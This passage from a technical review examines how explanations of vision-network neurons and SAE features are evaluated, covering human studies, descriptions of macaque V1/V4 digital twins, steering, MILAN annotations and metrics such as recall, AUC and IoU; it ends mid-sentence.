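A more recent study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), measures the two abilities on SAE features and compares six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions. The other two are DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3.

For each model, Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of a late layer, allowing at most 38 active features per patch. They then took 559 photographs from different ImageNet categories and chose the three features that mattered most for classifying each one, leaving out features that were active on more than 10% of patches. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

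In both parts of the study, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps showing where it is active in them, and a synthetic image generated to activate it. In one group of tasks, which measured localizability, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Colin and colleagues preferred clicking to a choice between two images because they had found that people can partly solve such choices by elimination.

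The score for a click depends on the new photograph's own heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

Clicking on the pixel with the highest value scores 1, and clicking on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5. Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average (m = 0.8). Clicking on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the others then scores 0.75, and clicking on one with a higher value than 40% scores 0.25.

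Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicking doesn't always average 0.5. A random click is equally likely to have any value of p, so its expected score is 0.75 − m/2. This is 0.5 if half of the pixels are below average but only 0.35 in the example above, so features active in small areas get somewhat lower scores than they should. Models with such features still had the highest localizability, so this flaw doesn't explain the main pattern in the results.

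The other group of tasks measured semanticity, or how well people can describe a feature. Participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. There were about 300 features per model and about three descriptions for each. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways:

- **Plausibility** is how well a description matches the feature's images according to CLIP. They cut out the most active area of each of the nine photographs, used CLIP to turn the nine cut-outs and the description into vectors, and averaged the cosine similarity between the description and each cut-out. Descriptions of other features score 0.19 on average.
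- **Agreement** is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. It is the average cosine similarity between the descriptions in a text embedding.

In an earlier version of the study, Colin and colleagues called this ability "nameability" and measured it by plausibility alone.

The table shows results from 377 participants and about 13,400 clicks and descriptions. The first three scores are medians, with localizability multiplied by 100.

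| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Models whose features are easier to locate also tend to have features that are easier to describe. Across the six models, localizability correlates with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82. Training on captions doesn't seem to make features easier to describe, since ViT-B scores higher than both CLIP and SigLIP on every measure of description.

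Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these ranked last in localizability and agreement and second to last in plausibility. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore not good evidence that they do. Older studies that relied on raters to judge whether neurons were interpretable could have the same problem.

### What the semanticity score leaves out

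Plausibility compares a description only with images that activate the feature strongly, so a label for a texture or pattern can still score well when it is too broad. A describability test can at least catch a description that also fits the wrong image.

The other weakness is that CLIP was the judge. CLIP is better with objects than with low-level patterns, so it may fail to match a precise description of an unusual weave to the images, which would make the feature look hard to describe. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other judges. The two models trained on labels always had the highest scores and SigLIP always had the lowest, but the order in between was less stable. CLIP's own features, for example, fell from third place to fifth when BLIP was the judge. All the judges were models that match images with text, so agreement between them doesn't rule out a shared weakness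 with textures.

Agreement between participants doesn't depend on CLIP, so its correlation with localizability is a useful check. But people can agree on a wrong description. If a feature responds to grass texture and all its images show dogs on lawns, three people may well write "dog".

Clicking is a limited measure of recognition because it tests whether people know where in an image a feature is active, not whether they know which images activate it. For a feature that responds to grainy photographs, there may be no particular place to click, even if people easily recognise the grain. Across the six models, those whose features had more concentrated activity tended to score higher on localizability (a correlation of 0.91) and plausibility (0.99). Features spread over a large area might therefore get low scores partly because the tasks direct attention to small areas. Participants may also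 have earned good scores by clicking on the main object, since Colin and colleagues chose features that were important for classifying the photographs.

### How common are patterns that people recognise but cannot describe?

A correlation across six models is not enough to answer this question. With only six points, a correlation of 0.84 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.98. The correlation also compares only the medians for whole models. If one feature in ten in each model were easy to locate but impossible to describe, the medians would hardly change, and the correlation could be just as high.

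Colin and colleagues give examples of features with all four combinations of high and low scores, including some that people located well but described badly. These examples show that the two scores can diverge, but not how often. They also rest on few answers, as the study collected fewer than two clicks per feature on average. A feature can count as easily located because of a single lucky click, or as badly described because three people wrote poor descriptions or CLIP gave good descriptions low scores.

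Laina and colleagues provide more evidence about how often people recognise a pattern they cannot describe, because they collected 60 answers of each type for each cluster. In every range of purity above 0.4, the advantage of examples over descriptions, totalled across ten clusters, is at most 29 points. A single cluster that people recognised 97% of the time from examples but could only guess at from a description would contribute 47 points. Such clusters must have been rare among the 120 in these ranges, unless descriptions did better than examples on many of the others. There could be a few more among the 20 clusters with the lowest purity.

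Patterns that people can recognise but not describe therefore seem to be a minority, at least when a description only has to separate the pattern from random photographs. The proportion could be higher among the neurons most relevant to this report. SeLa and MoCo group whole photographs, which often share a subject, and Colin and colleagues picked late-layer features that help to classify objects. Neither study tested the early and middle layers, where Network Dissection found most of its texture neurons.

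## How much of a neuron's preference can a detailed description capture?

The descriptions in the studies by Laina and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues were short. Current language models can write a paragraph about a neuron, covering colours, sizes, backgrounds and what can vary, and this can rule out many images that a short phrase would also fit. Perhaps most patterns that seem non-verbal just need a longer description.

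The best evidence for this view comes from *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model described 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The researchers then generated new images from the descriptions and used a predictive model of each neuron to estimate its response. For over 96% of the neurons, at least one new image had a stronger predicted response than 95% of ordinary photographs.

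### Digital twins

The neurons come from two areas of the brain, V1 and V4. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process images, and its neurons respond to edges and stripes of particular orientations and spacings. Formulas called Gabor functions describe these responses well, so V1 is a useful check on any new method. V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and combinations of colours, and no comparable formula describes their responses. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* (Willeke, Restivo and colleagues, 2026) reports V4 neurons that respond to oriented fur, grid-like patterns and eye-like shapes, and notes that these closely resemble what neurons in the early and middle layers of image classifiers detect.

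A monkey can look at only several thousand images in a session, so researchers build a digital twin of each neuron, a model that predicts its response to any image. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) built such twins from recordings of neurons in monkeys that viewed between 7,500 and 15,000 images per session. For V4, they ran the images through ResNet50, a network already trained to classify photographs, and fitted a function for each neuron that predicts its response from the activations in one of ResNet50's layers. For V1, they used the first layer of another classifier, ConvNeXt, and trained it further on the recordings.

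A digital twin computes a single number from an image, so it is itself a unit in a vision network. It can therefore be used to test whether words can describe such units, even if it copies the monkey's neuron imperfectly. Conclusions about the brain depend much more on the accuracy of the copy, and Lad and colleagues didn't show their generated images to any monkeys. Willeke and colleagues did run such a test with similar twins, using photographs and synthetic images optimised to activate particular neurons. For 55 neurons in one monkey, chosen because the model predicted them best, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses averaged 0.61. In its assessment, the journal eLife called the evidence generally solid but asked for more controls, including on how far the results depend on modelling choices.

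The choice of neurons is a bigger concern here. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose twins predicted average responses with a correlation above 0.4, which left 205 V4 neurons, about half of those recorded. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that V4 twins did worse than V1 twins partly because V4 neurons have more complex preferences. The excluded neurons may therefore include many of the hardest to describe.

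### From thirty photographs to two paragraphs

Lad and colleagues took each neuron through the same steps:

1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and select the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles images and text, describe each photograph in enough detail for someone to recreate it.
3. Give Gemini the captions of the 15 most activating photographs and ask for one paragraph on what activates the neuron. The paragraph should cover shapes, textures, colours, contrast, size and position, as well as what can vary without changing the response. A second paragraph describes what suppresses the neuron.
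4. Have Gemini turn each paragraph into 15 different prompts, and generate one image from each prompt with Imagen 4.0.
5. Rotate, shift and resize each image, and keep the version to which the twin responds most strongly (or most weakly, for suppression).
6. Find where the best image ranks among the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

Gemini writes the paragraphs from captions because models like it are better at comparing many texts than many pictures, especially when the pictures share only an orientation or a contour.

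An image suppresses a neuron when it pushes the neuron's activity below its usual level. This is only possible if the neuron is fairly active to begin with, so Lad and colleagues tested suppression on 166 V4 neurons and 343 V1 neurons.

The table shows the percentage of neurons whose response to the best image was among the most extreme 5% or 1% of responses. For comparison, Lad and colleagues applied the same rotations, shifts and size changes to random photographs.

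| Area and direction | 5%: descriptions | 5%: random | 1%: descriptions | 1%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V1, activation | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V4, suppression | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, suppression | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but the random baseline makes the difference look larger than it is. By definition, one photograph in twenty is in the top 5%. The chance that the best of 15 random photographs is in the top 5% is therefore

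1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54,

even without any rotation. The reported 8.8% and 8.1% are far lower, so the baseline can't have used the best of 15 images, as the score for the descriptions did. The results for the top 1% are more convincing. There the best of 15 random photographs would succeed for 14% of neurons, plus whatever rotation adds, compared with more than 80% for the descriptions.

### What the paragraphs did not have to get right

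The rotations covered the full circle, while shifts were at most 1.5% of the image's width or height and size changes at most 10%. A description therefore had to get the size roughly right but could leave out the orientation. Lad and colleagues included the full rotation because V1 neurons are sharply tuned to orientation and the image generator has no way to produce the preferred one. But preferred orientation is one of the main ways V1 neurons differ, so an explanation that leaves it out will wrongly predict activity for most images of edges and stripes.

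Keeping only the best of 15 images makes the test even easier to pass. For the imaginary neuron that responds to pets, the explanation "animal" would pass if even one of the 15 generated animals was a cat or a dog. "Dog" would pass too, because every generated dog activates the neuron and nobody checks whether cats do. The test therefore can't detect explanations that are too broad (low precision) or too narrow (low recall).

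The same is true of stripes. Suppose the explanation for the imaginary stripe neuron, which responds to a fifth of all spacings, is just "striped", and the generator produces 15 striped images with random spacings. Rotation takes care of the orientation, and the chance that at least one image has a suitable spacing is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. A single vague word could do as well as the detailed paragraphs did. A success rate of 96% therefore doesn't establish that the paragraphs are more accurate than "striped", although they may well be much more accurate.

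A stricter comparison would use images generated from other neurons' descriptions. Karantzas and colleagues found that the photographs that most activate one neuron often have strong effects on other neurons in the same area. A description could therefore pass a comparison with random photographs by mentioning something that many neurons respond to, such as high-contrast texture. Random photographs were easy wrong answers in the study by Laina and colleagues for the same reason.

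The top 5% is also a large target because it contains 60,000 photographs, while the paragraph is based on the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their images may activate a neuron less than those 15 do. They also warn that ImageNet, or similar data, went into every part of the procedure: the photographs, the captioning model, the image generator and the network inside the V4 twins. The results may not carry over to patterns that are rare in photographs, such as those in scientific images or artworks.

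Even a perfect description of the images that most and least activate a neuron might not predict its responses to the images in between. Karantzas and colleagues used a model of human similarity judgements to measure how similar each of about 200,000 images was to a V4 neuron's most and least activating images. For neurons that respond to many images to some degree, these two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variation in the twin's responses, compared with 13% for more selective neurons. The twin's responses contain no random noise, so the rest of the variation is real preference that the two similarities miss. A better similarity measure, or a more flexible function than the linear one they fitted, might explain more. But the similarities were measured against the images themselves, so these figures don't account for anything lost in describing the images in words.

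### Suppression in V1

The descriptions did much worse at suppressing V1 neurons than at anything else. For 40% of the neurons, no generated image produced a response in the lowest 10%. Fifteen random photographs would include one that did for 79% of neurons, so the descriptions did worse than chance at this threshold. Yet for 48% of the neurons, the best image produced a response in the lowest 1%. The descriptions seem to work very well for about half of these neurons and to mislead for most of the others.

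Lad and colleagues suggest two explanations. Many different kinds of image suppress a V1 neuron, and a single paragraph has to cover them all with one description. Words or image generators may also be too imprecise for properties such as the exact spacing of lines. But they point out that an imprecise image should miss the narrow range of activating images more easily than the broad range of suppressing ones. Imprecision alone would therefore make activation harder to achieve than suppression, whereas they found suppression harder.

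The images that suppress V1 neurons may help explain this. According to Karantzas and colleagues, they differ from the activating images in orientation, spacing, phase or texture structure. If a modest change in spacing or phase can turn activation into suppression, a phrase such as "fine parallel lines" describes both kinds of image. Images generated from that phrase might then activate the neuron they were supposed to suppress. Rotating them could correct a wrong orientation but not a wrong spacing.

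### What is lost in the text, and what comes back

Testing descriptions one neuron at a time doesn't show whether they preserve the differences between neurons, so Lad and colleagues compared every pair of neurons within an area. For each pair, they measured the similarity between the activity that the two neurons' most activating photographs produce across all the twins. They then measured the pair's similarity in other ways, for example by comparing the two neurons' descriptions in a text embedding. The table shows how strongly each of these other measures correlates with similarity in neural activity. A correlation of 1 would mean that all relations between neurons were preserved.

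| What represents each neuron | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its activating photographs, in an image embedding | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Captions of those photographs, in a text embedding | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| The one-paragraph description, in a text embedding | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Images generated from the description, in an image embedding | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| The twins' responses to the generated images | 0.49 | 0.25 |

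The correlation drops when photographs are converted to text and partly recovers when the text is converted back to images. The image generator received only text based on the description, so at least some of the information that seemed lost must still have been in the words, but the text embedding didn't capture it. Two descriptions may differ in a detail that barely changes the embedding but greatly changes the generated image. Lad and colleagues used a small embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a better one might capture more.

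In V4, the whole loss occurs in captioning the photographs, and condensing the captions into one paragraph loses nothing more. In V1, most of the loss occurs in the condensing. Captions can record the direction and spacing of the lines in each photograph, but the paragraph has to describe what all the photographs have in common. Longer text therefore preserves more about V1 neurons, although a set of captions is closer to a list of examples than to an explanation.

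Even after the descriptions are turned back into images, the V1 correlation is only 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the original photographs. Lad and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap comes from language itself or from the models that currently write and illustrate the descriptions.

### Describing a feature from a blank image

Lad and colleagues' descriptions depend on which photographs happen to be in the collection. If a texture appears mostly on one kind of animal, a model that looks for what the top photographs share may describe the animal. The steering method of Ferrando and colleagues avoids this, because it has Gemma 3 describe a feature from a blank image. At every position in one layer of the image encoder, the researchers replace the activation vector h with

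h + αdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the column of the SAE's matrix D that belongs to feature i, and α sets the strength of the change.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a description by generating images from it and calculating the probability that such an image activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph. A useless description would score about 0.5. They also tested InternVL3, another model that handles images and text. In the table, "top photographs" means the model wrote its description from the five photographs that most activated the feature, with the active areas highlighted.

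| Source of the description | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top photographs | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Top photographs with steering | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

These scores are less impressive than 96%, but the test is harder because it counts every generated image, not just the best one. A score of 0.838 means that a random photograph activates the feature more than an image made for it about one time in six. The descriptions are also shorter than those by Lad and colleagues and come from weaker models. Steering improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, so today's largest models might do better.

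The descriptions depend on the feature, although the model can also invent content. When the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 received the blank image without any steering, it described a bird in flight. But when Ferrando and colleagues steered with random directions of the same strength, the score fell to 0.44, compared with 0.69 for real directions on the same 1,000 features.

Steering also seems to help separate a feature from its usual surroundings. For one feature, the top photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active areas. For 125 of these features, highlighted photographs led to a description of an animal while steering led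 to a description of a background. When the researchers covered the inactive areas of the photographs instead of highlighting the active ones, the number fell to 23. Much of the confusion therefore came from the describing model seeing the surroundings of the active area, and covering them is a simpler remedy than steering.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that steering is particularly good at bringing out low-level features such as repeating patterns and surface textures. They base this on a count in which they took the best of three descriptions for each feature, as scored by their metrics, and sorted these by how abstract they were. The count shows which method scored best, but not how well the winning descriptions of textures predict activity. It also classifies descriptions rather than the features themselves, and a model that looks at a blank image may be more inclined to mention patterns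 because there is no scene to describe. Before counting, the researchers removed features whose best description scored poorly, which left about 5,000 of 7,690. The missing third could include many of the textures and patterns that words describe worst.

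## Why not compare an explanation with the correct description?

Lad et al. and Ferrando et al. tested descriptions by generating images and measuring how a neuron responded. If the correct description were known, it would be simpler to compare a new one with it. MILAN's evaluation made this comparison, using descriptions written by people as the standard.

### Sixty thousand human descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN and MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks: two versions each of AlexNet, the deeper classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, and one vision transformer. For each neuron, the researchers took the 15 images that activate it most and highlighted the most active regions. Crowdworkers then summarised everything inside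 the highlighted regions in one sentence. The researchers told them that the regions might show one thing or several. Three people described each neuron, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

MILAN learned from these descriptions to write its own. Given a neuron's highlighted regions E, it looks for the phrase d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d),

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. The second term gives an advantage to rarer phrases, since people could apply a phrase like "objects" to almost anything.

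Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. A language model turns every word into a vector that depends on its context, and each word is matched with the most similar word in the other text. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, suggest rescaling a raw score R to

(R − b)/(1 − b),

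where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Unrelated sentences then score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

The table shows the results for four networks. For each network, MILAN had learned only from the other networks' neurons. The last two columns show the results for Network Dissection's single labels and Mu and Andreas's formulas.

| Network and training images | Agreement between annotators | MILAN | Single labels | Formulas |
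|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

MILAN's descriptions are closer to the human descriptions than the human descriptions are to each other. Part of the difference may come from how the scores combine three human descriptions, but MILAN's wording is also plainer, and a short, common phrase is more likely to resemble what someone else wrote. Across all the tests on held-out neurons, MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words, while people's average 4.5 words and use about 4,600.

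The formulas score close to zero, although Mu and Andreas found that they match a neuron's active regions better than single labels do. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the formulas used a smaller vocabulary in this comparison, and that their complexity lowers the score. A person would not write "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", even if it predicts the neuron's activity better than "cradle" does.

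### The argument against a single correct description

The objection by Oikarinen and colleagues can be set out as an argument:

1. Similarity to a reference description measures an explanation's accuracy only if the neuron has a single correct description and someone can find it.
2. No single concept correctly describes a polysemantic neuron.
3. A non-verbal pattern has no short phrase that identifies it accurately.
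4. Many real neurons are polysemantic or respond to non-verbal patterns.
5. For many real neurons, similarity to a reference description therefore doesn't measure accuracy.

The second premise is the weakest, because a list can describe a polysemantic neuron correctly, although finding the complete list is harder. For one neuron in ResNet-152, the three annotators wrote "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". An explanation that mentions trees agrees with the first and third descriptions but not the second.

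The third premise is stronger. For a neuron in AlexNet's third layer, the annotators wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". These descriptions differ in meaning. The teeth of a comb fit the second but not the third, and the spokes of a wheel fit the third better than the second. The descriptions therefore lead to different predictions, and comparing their wording can't show which are right.

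A longer text might describe such a neuron correctly, and Lad and colleagues' paragraphs may do so for some neurons. But MILAN's annotators spent about 30 seconds on each neuron and wrote four or five words. A more accurate paragraph would probably score badly against their descriptions, because most of its words would have no close match in them.

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add an objection that applies even to neurons that respond to patterns with ordinary names. Annotators see only the images that activate a neuron most, so comparing an explanation with their descriptions tests how well it fits those images. If the imaginary pet neuron's top 15 images all happened to show dogs, annotators would write "dogs", and the correct explanation, "pets", would lose points.

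### Mesh, fabric and grey lines

Suppose a neuron responds to thin slanting lines that cross, on any material and in any colour. Three annotators look at the images that activate it most and write "mesh", "fabric" and "grey lines". The table uses invented numbers to compare two explanations. The probing dataset has 1,000 images, 20 of which activate the neuron.

| Explanation | Similarity to "mesh" | Similarity to "fabric" | Similarity to "grey lines" | Average | Images it fits | Of these, active |
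|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thin slanting lines that cross" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 25 | 18 |
| "textured material" | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 300 | 20 |

"Textured material" wins the text comparison, but only one in fifteen of the images that fit it activates the neuron, compared with 18 out of 25 for "thin slanting lines that cross". The outcome of the text comparison also depends on who the annotators were. If all three had written "grey lines", the accurate explanation would have won, and adding "grey" to it would probably have raised its score further, even though the neuron responds to any colour.

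Averaging over annotators who disagree tends to favour vague phrases, for a geometric reason. Many similarity measures turn each text into a vector of length 1 and multiply the vectors. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the vectors of the three reference descriptions, the average similarity of an explanation d to them is d · r̄, where r̄ is the average of the three vectors. The highest possible score is the length of r̄,

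|r̄| = √((1 + 2s)/3),

where s is the average similarity between the references. If s is 0.12, a fourth annotator who disagrees with the others as much as they disagree with each other will score 0.12. A phrase that lies exactly between the three references would score 0.64. There may be no such phrase, but a generic one is likely to come closer to that point than a specific one.

### One word for every neuron

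Bai, Iyer and colleagues reported a real case of this in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). They developed Describe-and-Dissect, which captions a neuron's top images and has a language model summarise the captions. To evaluate it, they compared its descriptions with MILAN's annotations for 103 neurons in ResNet-152. They chose neurons for which at least two of the three annotators had written similar descriptions, so agreement should have been better than usual. They also tested MILAN and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which uses CLIP to choose a label from a list of words. As a baseline, they gave every neuron the same description, "depictions".

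| Similarity measure | "depictions" | Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.854 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.848 |
| CLIP text embedding | 0.786 | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.788 |
| MPNet text embedding | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.122 |

"Depictions" scored better than all three methods on every measure, although it gives no information about any neuron. On two of the three measures, it was closer to the annotators' descriptions than those descriptions were to each other. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure, since using MPNet, another language model, reverses the order of the three. (The BERTScores are higher than those of Hernandez and colleagues, probably because they were not rescaled.) Bai and colleagues conclude that the annotations are too unreliable for comparing methods.

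Hernandez and colleagues report agreement only for whole networks, but Bai and colleagues break it down by layer. Agreement was lowest in the first of four groups of layers on all three measures. With CLIP, for example, it was 0.764 in the first group and between 0.785 and 0.803 in the others. The advantage of "depictions" over the best real method, also measured with CLIP, fell from 0.029 in the first group to about zero in the last two. This would be expected if early layers contain more patterns that are hard to put into words, but the differences are small and each group contains only some of the 103 neurons.

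An explanation can also agree well with people's descriptions without predicting the neuron's activity. Kopf and colleagues generated images from MILAN's descriptions and calculated how often these images activated the neuron more than ordinary photographs did. For late layers of six networks, the average was between 44% and 65%, where 50% is chance. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored between 78% and 95%. Some of MILAN's descriptions were as vague as "white areas" and "similar patterns". Image generators have trouble with such phrases, so the test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, but a person would also struggle to predict a neuron's activity from "similar patterns".

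### What human descriptions are still good for

Anyone can reuse human descriptions to score a new method on the same neurons without recruiting more people. The 60,000 descriptions cost about $4,800 in payments to workers, at 8 cents each. *DeViL* (2023), for example, used them to train a new method and compare it with two others. The average BERTScores were 0.382 for the new method, 0.381 for a general captioning model and 0.362 for MILAN. Differences this small are hard to interpret when "depictions" can score higher than serious methods.

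Reusing MILAN's annotations also has limits. They cover neurons in seven older networks, so they can't help with a new model or its SAE features. And because they have been public for years, explainers may have been trained on them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) raises this problem for explanations of language models' components, where a system can reproduce experts' published findings from memory.

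Human descriptions are also useful because they show how people naturally talk about a neuron's images. People have to be able to use an explanation, and familiar words are easier to apply than a formula with ten labels. But whether a phrase sounds natural doesn't determine whether it is correct, so evaluations should score the two separately.

If three annotators describe the same images in unrelated ways, their disagreement suggests that the neuron has low describability, but it doesn't show why they disagreed. The pattern may have no name, the neuron may be polysemantic, or one annotator may have been careless.

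Agreement between explainers doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *DECODE* (2026), a study of language-model features, several automatic explainers agreed on "careful examination of records" for one feature, but an expert who checked this against the feature's activating examples found several mismatches. An accurate label may also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) analysed human-written labels for 722 language-model features and found that a label leaves as much uncertainty about which feature it describes as a choice between about seven equally likely features. Labels for the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 could easily be ambiguous in the same way.

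Hernandez and colleagues describe their comparison as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. The objection therefore applies mainly to later studies that use the annotations to choose the best explanations. Crowdworkers can instead help with that choice by judging which images an explanation fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) evaluates explanations by how well they correlate with a neuron's activations across all images.

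### Neurons that come with a name

Researchers can avoid unreliable annotators by testing explanation methods on the final layer of a classifier, with the class names as reference descriptions. Bai and colleagues did this with the 1,000 final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, and Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions were closer to the class names than MILAN's on all three of their measures.

These tests are useful for ruling out bad methods, since a method that can't recognise a neuron for coffee mugs is unlikely to do better on one for an unusual weave. But passing them is only weak evidence that a method works on nameless patterns, because training has pushed every neuron in the tests to respond to one class of things that people already have a word for. Even for a class with a distinctive texture, such as ImageNet's "chainlink fence", the neuron has to respond to the fence and not to every lattice.

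In another experiment, Bai and colleagues replaced the captions in Describe-and-Dissect with single words from a list of 20,000 common English words. In the final layer, similarity to the class names, measured with MPNet, fell only from 0.459 to 0.447. In the middle layers, where there are no correct names to compare with, they judged from examples that single words made the descriptions much worse. A method limited to single words can therefore look almost as good as one that writes phrases if the test includes only neurons that a word or two can describe.

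Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. They use neurons with known concepts to test which metrics give correct explanations the highest scores, but warn that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from those in hidden layers.

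## How does a metric match an explanation directly to the neuron's behaviour?

A neuron in the middle of a network has no class name to check an explanation against, so researchers compare the explanation with the neuron's activity.

### A score computed from two lists

Oikarinen and colleagues call their general scheme for this NeuronEval. The network turns the probing dataset into the activation vector a, and the concept source turns the explanation into the concept vector c. A metric M then compares the two vectors:

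score = s_M(a, c).

In this formula, the explanation's wording affects the score only through c, so direct matching also works for example images and for patterns without a name.

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into this scheme. The studies differ in their metric, concept source and probing dataset, and in whether an entry stands for an image, a pixel or a word. With these choices separated, researchers can change only the metric and find out which metrics work.

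### A lattice in ten images out of a thousand

Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 1,000 images, the ten that show a fine lattice. Its activation vector has a 1 for each of those images and a 0 for the rest. Someone explains the neuron as "patterned surface", which applies to the ten lattice images but also to ten others, such as images of a tiled floor and a flowered curtain.

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
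|---|---|---|
| Explanation applies | 10 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) |
| Explanation doesn't apply | 0 false negatives (FN) | 980 true negatives (TN) |

Several metrics need only these four counts.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning | "Patterned surface" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of active images to which the explanation applies | 10/10 = 1 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the images it applies to that are active | 10/20 = 0.5 |
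| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | Overlap between the two groups of images, divided by their combined size | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | Share of all n images on which the vectors agree | 990/1,000 = 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | Average of the shares correct among active and inactive images | 0.995 |

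F1 equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so these two metrics always rank explanations in the same order.

Recall is perfect even though half of the explanation's predictions of activity are wrong, because the formula for recall doesn't include false positives. Even the explanation "image" would have a recall of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the explanation as a predictor of it. Under that convention, raters who look only at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether a description fits them are measuring recall. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* calls the same measurement precision because it treats the raters' judgement as the truth and the neuron as the predictor.

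### Metrics that can use degrees

Other metrics can take into account how strongly the neuron activates, how well the explanation applies, or both.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, compares every active image with every inactive one. It is the share of pairs in which the explanation applies more to the active image, with ties counting half:

AUC = (pairs with c_active > c_inactive + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs.

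The lattice neuron has 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one active and one inactive image. "Patterned surface" gets 9,800 right and ties on 100. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 9,850/9,900, or 0.995. The ten false positives barely lower the AUC because they are only 1% of the inactive images. If the explanation applied to 99 inactive images, its AUC would still be 0.95, although about nine in ten of its predictions of activity would be wrong.

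Inverse AUC swaps the roles of the two vectors. It is the probability that an image fitting the explanation activates the neuron more than one that doesn't, which here is 0.75. Kopf et al. and Ferrando et al. used this version when they compared generated images with ordinary photographs.

Mean activation difference (MAD) also starts from the images that fit the explanation:

MAD = average a where the explanation applies − average a elsewhere.

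For "patterned surface", this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A perfect explanation of the lattice neuron would score 1.

Correlation measures whether the two vectors rise and fall together across the whole dataset. With μ for a vector's mean and σ for its standard deviation,

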